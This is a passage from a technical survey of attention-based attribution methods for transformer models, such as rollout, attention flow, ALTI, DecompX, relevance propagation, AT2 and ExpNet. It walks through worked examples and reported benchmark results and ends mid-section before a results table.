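| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best in both tests, and correcting attention for value vectors alone clearly improved on the raw weights. Including the residual connection and normalisation made the norm-based scores worse, even though the scores then covered more of the computation. The researchers think this happened because the scores still leave out the feed-forward network and because the residual connection dominates.

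A correlation of 0.31 is still low, perhaps partly because most words in these sentences have almost no effect on the answer, so their ranking is largely noise. The test also suits value zeroing, since both measure the effect of removing something. The same researchers also tested RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but these too are encoders that fill in masked words. Applying the method to a long prompt would take a lot of computation, because a complete map for 1,000 tokens requires rerunning every layer 1,000 times.

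### Are the corrected scores more stable?

None of these experiments measured whether the corrected scores for a given text change less than raw weights do after a small edit, added noise or retraining. The closest evidence comes from Kobayashi and colleagues, who repeated their 2021 analysis on 25 BERT models trained from different seeds. The average share of a hidden state that came from context was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, but individual token scores could still vary a great deal. The correlation between this share and word frequency varied more from seed to seed than the same correlation computed with raw weights (a standard deviation of 0.11 against 0.07, excluding special tokens).

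The translation experiment gives mixed evidence on stability. Across the five seeds, the standard deviation of the error rate in the best layer was 1.5 points with norm-based scores and 3.7 with raw weights. But when Kobayashi and colleagues used only the head with the highest average score, four seeds had error rates of about 25% and the fifth had 77.5%.

Norm-based scores probably share much of the instability of raw attention, because the attention weight is one of the two factors in their formula. When a higher attention score gives "funny" the same weight as "gripping", as in the earlier example, the norm-based scores change from 1.20, 0.54 and 0.10 to 0.92, 0.83 and 0.08. "Gripping" had more than twice the score of "funny" and is now only slightly ahead, although the prediction has hardly changed. Value zeroing uses the same weights, so its scores should change similarly.

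Effective attention, by contrast, changes only from 0.40, 0.36 and −0.20 to 0.41, 0.37 and −0.20. It depends on the weights only through the head's output, so it stays the same when the output does. For the same reason, it can't be used to determine whether "gripping" had most of the weight or none. This stability also isn't guaranteed in a real head. For texts of up to 64 tokens in BERT, effective attention is normally the same as raw attention. In longer texts, a small change in the output can cause a large change in the scores if some value vectors are nearly combinations of others.

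## Tracing influence through all the layers

Norm-based scores and value zeroing describe one layer at a time. They measure how much one position uses the hidden state at another, but above the first layer each hidden state already mixes information from many words. A large weight on the position of "funny" in layer 6 therefore applies to that mixture rather than to the word alone. Explaining a prediction in terms of the input words requires tracing influence back through every layer.

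Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed the problem in a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". Above the third layer, the classification token's attention was almost uniform. They also blanked out each token in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the token's attention weight. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.09 in the fourth and 0.29 in the last.

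### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to combine the weights of all layers. Attention rollout treats each weight as the share of information that one position takes from another. It averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix $W^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12W^{(l)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad \text{rollout}=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

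Take the two-word review "not funny" in a two-layer model whose classifier reads the final hidden state at "funny". In layer 1, the position of "not" gives weights of 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to "funny", and the position of "funny" gives 0.8 and 0.2. In layer 2, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 at "not", and 0.2 and 0.8 at "funny". After averaging with the identity matrix, the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.32\\0.44&0.56\end{pmatrix}$$

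The bottom row estimates how much each input token contributes to the hidden state that the classifier uses. "Not" gets 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, although its raw weight in layer 2 was only 0.2. The position of "funny" attended mostly to itself in layer 2, but its hidden state already contained a good deal of information about "not" from layer 1.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a word's score is the most that can flow to it from the top. "Not" can receive 0.1 through its own middle position and 0.4 through the middle position of "funny", for a total of 0.5. "Funny" can receive 0.1 and 0.6 through the same two positions, for a total of 0.7. The scores need not sum to one because Abnar and Zuidema compute a separate flow for each word.

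On the verb task, raw attention in the final layer had a correlation of 0.29 with scores obtained by blanking out words, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Its correlation with gradients was 0.46, compared with 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer already had correlations of 0.69 with the blanking scores and 0.53 with gradients, so rollout hardly improved on it.

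The correlations also seem to depend heavily on one special token. In the first layer, rollout must rank the words in the same order as raw attention, since adding the identity matrix only raises the classification token's own score. Yet in that layer, rollout's correlation with blanking out is 0.32, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. On film reviews, with a smaller version of BERT, raw attention, rollout and flow all correlated with gradients at 0.14 or less.

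### What a chain of weights leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores value vectors. An attention sink with a very short value vector still passes on a large share of the score. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks. The original formula includes residual connections, contrary to what Mondal and Jagtap write, but it assumes that they always matter as much as attention. Over 12 layers, this half-and-half split lets only $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, of a position's content come straight up through the residual connections. With the average context share of 18.8% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the figure would be about 8%.

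All rollout scores are positive, so contributions that cancel in the model add up in the map, and the map for "not funny" cannot show that "not" reverses the meaning. Rollout also does not use the classifier, so it gives the same map for the label "positive" as for "negative". Flow has the same limitations.

Abnar and Zuidema point out that rollout and flow favour the start of the text in language models that generate text, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any rollout score that reaches it stays there. If it is a sink that receives 90% of every other token's attention, each layer moves 45% of the remaining score onto it, and after 12 layers it has over 99.9% of the total. Abnar and Zuidema suggest first adjusting the weights for how many tokens each position can attend to.

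### Attention flow and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) used game theory to justify attention flow theoretically in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. The Shapley value is a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the average amount by which their arrival raises the payoff, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Players who never change the payoff get nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, and the shares add up to the total payoff. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies these rules and also gives each player, when games are combined, the sum of their shares in the separate games.

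In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, the players are tokens in a single layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members. The flow is computed once for the whole network and doesn't depend on which players are in the group. Adding a token to a group therefore always raises the payoff by that token's outflow, so the outflow is its Shapley value. The argument fails for players in different layers, because blocking one would change the flow through those below it.

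That flow scores are Shapley values means less than it appears to, because any list of scores consists of Shapley values for the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Shapley values are informative only when the payoff is something that matters, such as the model's prediction with only some of the words present. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct, but they say it reflects confidence. It cannot reflect confidence when the flow starts from one position, such as the classification token, because the weights leaving each position sum to one and the total flow is therefore always one.

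Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, raise a different objection, that a network can have many maximum flows. If a single maximum flow is used to score both words of "not funny", "not" can receive anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and "funny" receives the rest of the total. Shapley values are unique, so scores that depend on which maximum flow an algorithm finds cannot be Shapley values. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same graph in two ways and got different flows for every sentence they tried. The rollout scores of 0.44 and 0.56 also match one of the possible maximum flows, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that rollout cannot give Shapley values.

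The objection does not affect Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, because the size of the largest flow to a single word is unique even when several routings achieve it. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends flow to models that generate text and defines the payoff as the sum of these separate maximum flows. It calls the resulting match with Shapley values trivial.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's own remedy adds a penalty that grows without limit as any pipe becomes empty or full, which leaves only one best flow. They also tried new capacities, including each attention weight multiplied by its gradient, with negative products set to zero. The table lists the average fall in the predicted probability after masking 10% to 90% of the tokens in BERT classifiers, from largest (best) to smallest.

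| Scores | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, weights times gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. Flow did slightly better than raw attention on four, but most of the improvement came from the gradients, which make the explanation specific to the class being explained.

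### ALTI

A natural next step is to keep rollout's multiplication and replace the attention weights with better scores. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, do this with a method called ALTI. They start from Kobayashi and colleagues' exact split of the attention output, including the residual connection and normalisation, into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each token $j$. But they do not score a token by the length of its vector. They measure how close the vector comes to the full output $y_i$, adding up absolute differences:

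$$c_{ij}\propto\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)$$

The scores for each position are rescaled to sum to one, and rollout then multiplies the layers' score matrices together. Adding an identity matrix is unnecessary because the vectors already include the residual connection.

Suppose three words contribute (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1) to an output of (3, 1). Measured by absolute values, the output's length is 4 and the contributions' distances from it are 1, 3 and 4. Subtracting each distance from 4 leaves 3, 1 and 0, so the words score 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Norm-based scores would give the first two words about 0.38 each and the third 0.24, even though the second word's contribution has the opposite sign from the output in the second coordinate. Ferrando and colleagues use absolute differences because a few dimensions of BERT's hidden states have very large values,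 which would dominate the distances if squared.

The scores were tested by deleting words from the input of fine-tuned BERT models. The table includes GlobEnc, which combines norm-based scores across layers, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Scores | SST-2, comprehensiveness | SST-2, sufficiency | IMDb, comprehensiveness | IMDb, sufficiency |
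|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

Most of ALTI's advantage comes from scoring by distance to the output. On SST-2, with the same chain of layers, norm-based scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.134, while distance-based scores reached 0.300 with squared differences and 0.317 with absolute differences.

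Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned ten BERT models that had started from different random seeds. ALTI's top 25% of tokens overlapped more between models than those of the gradient methods, and its full rankings also agreed more. They count this as robustness, but consistency across seeds doesn't necessarily mean greater faithfulness.

### DecompX

ALTI still reduces each contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer, so it loses the contribution's direction. If a word adds the vector (1, 0) at one position and (−1, 0) at another, and the next layer adds the two together, they cancel and the word has no effect. Combining positive scores across layers would still count the word twice.

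Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying the vectors themselves through the model. At every layer, they split each hidden state into one vector for each input token:

$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

Attention is easy to apply to the parts, because with its weights held fixed it only multiplies and adds. Normalisation works the same way once its standard deviation is known. The feed-forward network is harder because its activation function scales each number by a factor that depends on the number itself. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero and the value that the network actually computed, then multiplies every part by that line's slope. It also divides the learned constants that each layer adds among the tokens, giving more to those whose vectors are long and lie along the same line as the constants.

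After the last layer, the parts also pass through the classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative score for every class, and the scores for a class sum exactly to its logit.

The straight-line approximation can miss the most important word. Suppose a unit outputs zero for any negative input, and "funny" contributes 3 to it while "not" contributes −3.1. The total is −0.1, so the output and the slope are both 0. Neither word gets credit, although "not" switched the unit off. Holding the attention weights fixed has a similar effect, since a word gets no credit for changing where other words attend.

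Even so, DecompX did much better than the earlier methods when Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in BERT. On SST-2, the predicted probability fell by an average of 0.627, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 0.703, compared with 0.515 for ALTI and 0.579 for integrated gradients. When they kept only the top 10% of tokens on SST-2, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points with DecompX, compared with 7.3 for the next-best method that tracks vectors.

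Some of DecompX's lead may come from its signed scores. ALTI's scores have no signs, so it can rank strong evidence *against* the predicted class near the top, and masking that evidence raises the class's probability. Modarressi and colleagues also scored the gradient methods by vector length, which discards their signs. In an ablation, leaving out the classifier, and so the signs, hurt DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward networks, which fits this explanation. Comparing DecompX with signed gradient scores would show how much of the improvement comes from tracking the vectors.

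### Gradient-weighted maps

A cheaper way to make a map depend on the class is to weight each layer's attention by gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, compute how fast the logit of a chosen class changes with each attention weight. They multiply this gradient $\nabla A$ by a relevance score $R$ for the same weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. Rollout then combines the layers:

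$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\text{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)}\big)^+$$

The three-word review shows why the maps differ by class. "Gripping", "funny" and "slow" have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the logit for "positive" has gradients of 2, 1.8 and −1 with respect to them. If we use the weights in place of relevance scores and multiply each by its gradient, we get 1.20, 0.54 and −0.10, so the map for "positive" shows only "gripping" and "funny". If the logit for "negative" is the same number with its sign reversed, the attention weights stay the same but the gradients become −2, −1.8 and 1, so the map for "negative" shows only "slow".

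Setting negative products to zero in every layer makes the map omit some influence that helps the class. If one layer weakens evidence that would count against the class in a later layer, the two negative steps together help the class, but the map drops both.

These are the Transformer Attribution maps that Hu and colleagues later smoothed with noise. In Chefer and colleagues' own test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, removing the most important pixels first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 17.0 for their maps, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention (smaller is better). Rollout came much closer to the best method here than in the BERT experiments. Using only the layer nearest the output gave 18.0, so tracing through all the layers added little.

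### Relevance propagation

The relevance scores in these maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. It starts with the logit of one class and divides that amount among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the words. In a layer that only multiplies inputs $x_j$ by parameters $w_{ji}$ and adds them up, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

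$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_jw_{ji}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'i}}R_i,\qquad \sum_jR_j=\sum_iR_i$$

The second equation, the conservation rule, requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer. In the three-word review, a logit of 1.64 divides into 1.20, 0.54 and −0.10. Without conservation, the final scores would not add up to the prediction, and some layers or paths could count for too much or too little.

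Attention breaks the rule because it multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. The usual extension of the formula multiplies each factor by its gradient. For a product $av$, this assigns $av$ to the weight and $av$ to the value, which add up to twice the product.

The weights' share of the relevance then passes through the softmax, which changes the total again. Multiplying each attention score by its gradient turns relevances of 1.20, 0.54 and −0.10 on the weights into 0.39, 0.05 and 0 on the scores, so the total falls from 1.64 to 0.44. If all three words contributed equally before weighting, changing the weights would make no difference, and the total would therefore fall to zero.

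Normalisation is worse because doubling a hidden state barely changes its normalised value. The only change comes from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The products of inputs and gradients therefore sum to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, fix both steps by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when passing relevance backwards through the model. Attention then only adds up value vectors, and normalisation only rescales, so both conserve relevance. For the review, this again gives 1.20, 0.54 and −0.10. The method has the same drawback as DecompX, because the scores leave out the words' influence on the attention weights.

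*AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) keeps that influence. It gives half the relevance of each product to the value and half to the weight, then uses a straight-line approximation to pass the weight's half through the softmax. In the review, the values and the weights each get 0.82, but only 0.22 of the weights' share reaches the attention scores. The remaining 0.60 goes to the constant term of the approximation, so it is not assigned to any particular word.

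Chefer and colleagues instead fix this by rescaling the relevance of the two inputs so that their totals are positive and sum to the right amount. This also prevents extremely large scores. For example, if a residual connection carries 100 and the layer adds −99, a relevance of 1 would, without rescaling, be divided into 100 and −99, which conserves the total. With rescaling, the two inputs get about 0.503 and 0.497. However, the layer's update then gets positive relevance even though it opposed the residual.

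An explanation can conserve the logit without being faithful, for example by dividing it equally among all the words. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the conservation rule as one of five choices that determine what an attribution method measures. Another is what counts as a missing word. They argue that studies should report these choices with every heat map, because methods based on different choices often give different explanations of the same prediction.

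### Statistical filtering of attention maps

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) returns to plain attention weights and tries to remove the noise from them. Its method for vision transformers, RFEM, multiplies the layers as rollout does but keeps the heads separate. In each head's combined map, it sets scores at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean to 1 and the rest to 0. If nine patches score 1 and a tenth scores 5, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation 1.2, so with $K=1$ only the tenth patch is set to 1. RFEM then adds up the filtered maps, weighting each head by its highest score. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for a chosen class.

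RFEM keeps the heads separate by linking each one to the head with the same number in the next layer. But each layer adds its heads' outputs together, so heads with the same number have no special connection. Renumbering the heads in one layer would therefore change the explanation without changing the model.

The table gives results on photographs of Mexican buildings. Deletion is the area under the prediction curve as the most important pixels are removed. Instability measures how much a map changes relative to a small change in the image. Lower is better in every column. SAW is an earlier method that weights attention by gradients before rollout, and GradCAM is a gradient method adapted from its use in older image networks.

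| Method | Deletion | Instability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 2.34 | 0.011 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 1.76 | 0.012 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 3.59 | 0.030 |
| GradCAM | 0.414 | 6.22 | 0.032 |
| SAW | 0.296 | 3.79 | 0.043 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 6.11 | 0.090 |
| Chefer and colleagues' maps | 0.325 | 13.51 | 0.182 |

Filtering improved on rollout in both faithfulness and stability with almost no extra computation. Adding class information made the maps more faithful but less stable, probably because small changes in the image affect gradients more than attention weights. The ranking of the methods varied across tests, though. On a second dataset of more complex scenes, AttnLRP had the best deletion score, and all the methods scored between 0.312 and 0.325. AttnLRP also came first, ahead of RFEM-Class, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs in a test that compares removing the most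 important regions first with removing the least important first.

The differences in stability are large but hard to interpret on their own, because the rollout maps that were stable in *Does Explainability Transfer?* were also nearly flat. Ayyar and colleagues report that RFEM-Class matched human gaze better than most other methods, but matching human gaze is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

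### Costs in larger models

Attention flow is the least practical of these methods for long texts. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the time by 16. Even for a ten-word sentence, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured 2.3 seconds for flow and 0.15 seconds for rollout. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their image experiments because it was too slow.

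DecompX needs a lot of memory because it stores a vector for every pair of tokens. With BERT's dimensions, a 1,000-token text, which is longer than BERT accepts, would take 768 million numbers per layer. A 10,000-token prompt in a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers would take about 400 billion per layer. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method even on GPT-2, so DecompX's strong results on BERT are weak evidence of how well it would work on current language models.

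Relevance propagation scales better because AttnLRP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to language models such as Llama 2. The direct comparisons of rollout, flow, ALTI and DecompX described here all used encoders that classify text, so it is unclear which would do best on a model that generates text, where the first token can receive most of the attention.

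## Learning which attention heads to trust

A generative language model can have over a thousand attention heads, and the simplest way to get one score per token from them is to average their weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that this works well for some models and badly for others. Part of the reason is that heads do different jobs. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about field goals in a football report, one head attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

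Several researchers therefore keep the raw weights as inputs and learn from examples how much to rely on each head. The result depends on the training target, which can be the measured effect of removing text or the words that people mark as important.

### AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which scores how much each source influenced a model's response. A source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage that was in the model's context when it generated the response. It counts as influential if removing it would make the model less likely to generate the same response.

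Let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $s$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is a weighted sum over all the heads:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Each head has one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, which is the same for every text. If all the coefficients are equal, the scores rank sources as averaged attention does, and this is where training starts. It then has four steps:

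1. Take a prompt and the model's response, and remove each source with a probability of one half. A mask hides the removed tokens from every head in every layer.
2. Run the model again and record the probability of the original response.
3. Add up the scores of the sources that remain, and use the total as a prediction of that probability.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that, over many removals and many texts, the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (converted to logits).

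Suppose a model reads three sentences about a film and answers "95 minutes" when asked for the film's length. The model has two heads, with learned coefficients of 1 and 0.1.

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It runs for 95 minutes. | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| It was shot in Spain. | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| It opens on Friday. | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

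Averaged attention ranks the release date first. Suppose the probability of "95 minutes" is 0.95 with all three sentences, 0.20 without the first, 0.94 without the second and 0.90 without the third. In these four cases, the AT2 scores of the sentences that are kept add up to 0.79, 0.28, 0.67 and 0.63. The correlation between these totals and the logits of the four probabilities is 0.98, compared with 0.56 for averaged attention. Training would therefore favour coefficients like these.

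Correlation ignores scale, and AT2 computes it separately for each text. Scores can therefore be compared within a text, but the training does not ensure that a score of 0.5 means the same thing in two different texts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is how much the response's log-probability falls after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources. In the example, removing the top-ranked sentence under AT2 gives a drop of $\ln(0.95/0.20)$, or 1.56, while removing the top-ranked sentence under averaged attention gives only 0.05. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities over many random removals. For the four cases above, it is 1 for AT2 and 0.8 for averaged attention.

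Both tests measure what AT2 learned to predict, which gives it an advantage over methods without that training. The comparison is still informative because the test texts are new and because a method that makes fresh removals for every text has the same advantage.

### Results and cost

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, with 400 examples from each. They compared AT2 with averaged attention, the size of the gradient for each source, and a linear model fitted to between 32 and 256 removals from the text being explained. The linear model gives a rough upper limit on AT2's performance, because AT2 predicts the effects of removals without making them.

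AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, whether the sources were single tokens or whole sentences. It did about as well as the linear model did with many removals. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly, so the attention weights contained useful information that averaging had hidden.

Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a response took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Those figures include recomputing the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention do not store. The alternative needs at least 32 forward passes per response for similar quality, so AT2 saves compute overall after about 2,000 responses. The *AT2* package on PyPI can load ready-made coefficients for a few popular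 models, so users of those models can skip the training.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to improve answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones. They scored the passages, kept only the highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning by averaged attention or by 32 removals per question.

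AT2 surprisingly beat real removals here, but 32 random removals give a noisy estimate for a single question, whereas AT2 learned from the HotpotQA training set. The experiment is better evidence that AT2's scores are useful than that they are faithful, because a faithful score would be high for an irrelevant passage that had misled the model, and pruning would keep that passage.

### Attributing an answer to the model's own reasoning

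Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and AT2 can treat the sentences of those thoughts as sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, using questions that require reasoning about a passage and opinion questions about world affairs. The methods ranked as before. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients, and performed close to the fitted linear model.

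An attribution method can score well on these tests without revealing the reasoning behind an answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that a chain of thought usually states the answer before the final response begins. With the chain of thought in context, the four models in that study gave the answer tokens a typical probability of over 99.6%, so predicting them was little more than copying. An accurate attribution method will then point to the sentence the model copied.

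In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B is asked how important religious freedom is, and its response repeats the end of its thoughts almost word for word. AT2, averaged attention and the fitted linear model all highlight that passage. They correctly identify where the wording came from, but this does not explain how the model reached its opinion.

Finding the earlier steps requires attributing the thoughts as well as the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this by deleting each step in turn and measuring how much less likely every later step becomes. One forward pass per deletion measures the effect on all the later steps, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On school mathematics problems, the resulting scores did up to 15 to 30% better in a removal test, depending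 on the model, than those from an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time.

Unlike AT2, Wei and colleagues' method makes new removals for every text. If two steps state the same fact, it credits neither, because removing one leaves the other. AT2's training sometimes removes both, so its coefficients can reflect the value of repeated facts. A variant of Wei and colleagues' method also removes random pairs of steps.

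### ExpNet

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains ExpNet, a small network with 417 parameters, to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a label. ExpNet explains a BERT classifier whose parameters stay fixed. For each token, it receives two numbers from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, the attention from the classification token to that token and the attention in the opposite direction. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the token is important.

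The training data came from three tasks. HateXplain contains hateful and offensive social media posts in which people have marked the words that justify the label. For SST-2 (film reviews) and CoLA (sentences with grammatical errors), Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked such words in the training texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly.

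The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the marked words. GAE is a later version of Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted maps.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
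| GradCAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| GAE | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest score on every task, but the comparison depends heavily on how many words each method marked. ExpNet marked every token with a probability above 0.5, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number. On CoLA that number was 15, which usually covered almost the whole sentence. Most of the other methods therefore found over 90% of the important words, but only about 21% of the words they marked were important. Marking every word would give an F1 of about 0.355, so their CoLA scores barely measure how they rank words. The 0.387 score for random marking must be wrong or calculated differently, because random marking cannot average more than 0.355 on the same texts.

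On SST-2, ExpNet marked more than twice as many words as the human annotators did, which helped it find 66% of the important ones. AUROC is a fairer measure here because it needs no cut-off. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen important word scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. ExpNet's AUROC was above 0.7 on all three tasks and the highest on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two.

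It is also unclear how independent the test labels are. Mihaila writes that two people annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but writes in the appendix that they verified some of the labels Claude had produced. If the appendix is right, the test favours a network trained on Claude's labels.

### Why agreement with people cannot show faithfulness

The people and the language model that marked the words were explaining the correct label, not BERT's prediction. Their marks would be the same for any classifier that got the answer right, even one that relied on something else in the text, so agreement with the marks measures plausibility.

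Half of ExpNet's inputs cannot affect BERT's prediction. These inputs are the last-layer attention weights from ordinary tokens to the classification token. Each one changes only the ordinary token's own hidden state, but BERT's classifier uses only the classification token's final hidden state. Yet a version of ExpNet that Mihaila trained on these weights alone had the best HateXplain score of all, 0.503, compared with 0.473 for the full network. The weights presumably help because BERT computes them from hidden states that contain information about each word, so they can indicate which words people find offensive.

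Mihaila argues for preferring plausibility mainly because faithfulness tests have weaknesses. Removing words produces unnatural text, a model can compensate for a missing word through other parts of its network, and there is no independent record of the right explanation to check against. Mihaila adds that in high-stakes uses such as medicine and law, it matters most that people can understand the explanation.

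Agreement with people does not measure what the model did, even though the objections to removal tests are serious. High-stakes uses also carry the danger shown by Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge. Mihaila partly accepts this and recommends presenting ExpNet's output as explanations that match how annotators reason.

ExpNet could still help point readers to the relevant words in a long text. It is less suited to debugging, because developers usually want to explain mistakes, and ExpNet learned only from correct predictions and from labels that leave out words a classifier should not have used.

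### What removal effects leave out

Training on removals ties the scores to the model's behaviour, but it also defines a sentence's importance as the effect of removing it. If the model has already learned a fact in training, removing the sentence that states it changes little, so the sentence gets a low score. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this with four attribution methods, most of them based on removals, but did not include AT2. They compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning the model on some of the same information. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

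Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because the sentence supports the answer in both cases. That is a fair complaint if the scores are meant as citations for checking whether an answer is true. But if they are meant to explain the model, the change in scores may be accurate, since the fine-tuned model no longer needs the sentence.

AT2 is also limited by its use of attention weights as inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model attends to whatever helps it predict the next token, including evidence for words it does not write. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 and then writes "cat", it has probably attended to evidence for both. AT2 also adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent two sentences that matter only in combination. Unlike norm-based scores, it cannot correct for the length of each token's value vector, because it has only one coefficient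 per head.

### Attention as a source of citations

Attention can also produce citations without any learned coefficients. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) averages the heads of one layer near the middle of the model. For each token of the answer, it keeps the two document tokens with the highest weights, then combines these across the phrase that needs a citation. A second version adds the attention from grammatically related words, such as "company", "earned" and "2012" when finding evidence for "one million dollars".

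Ding and colleagues tested both agreement with people and the effect of removing the chosen text. The table gives results for the language model Qwen2 7B on two datasets. Accuracy is the share of phrases for which the method chose the passage or sentence that people had marked as evidence. The drop is the fall in a phrase's log-probability after removing the chosen text. The first method in the table compares averaged hidden states instead of using attention.

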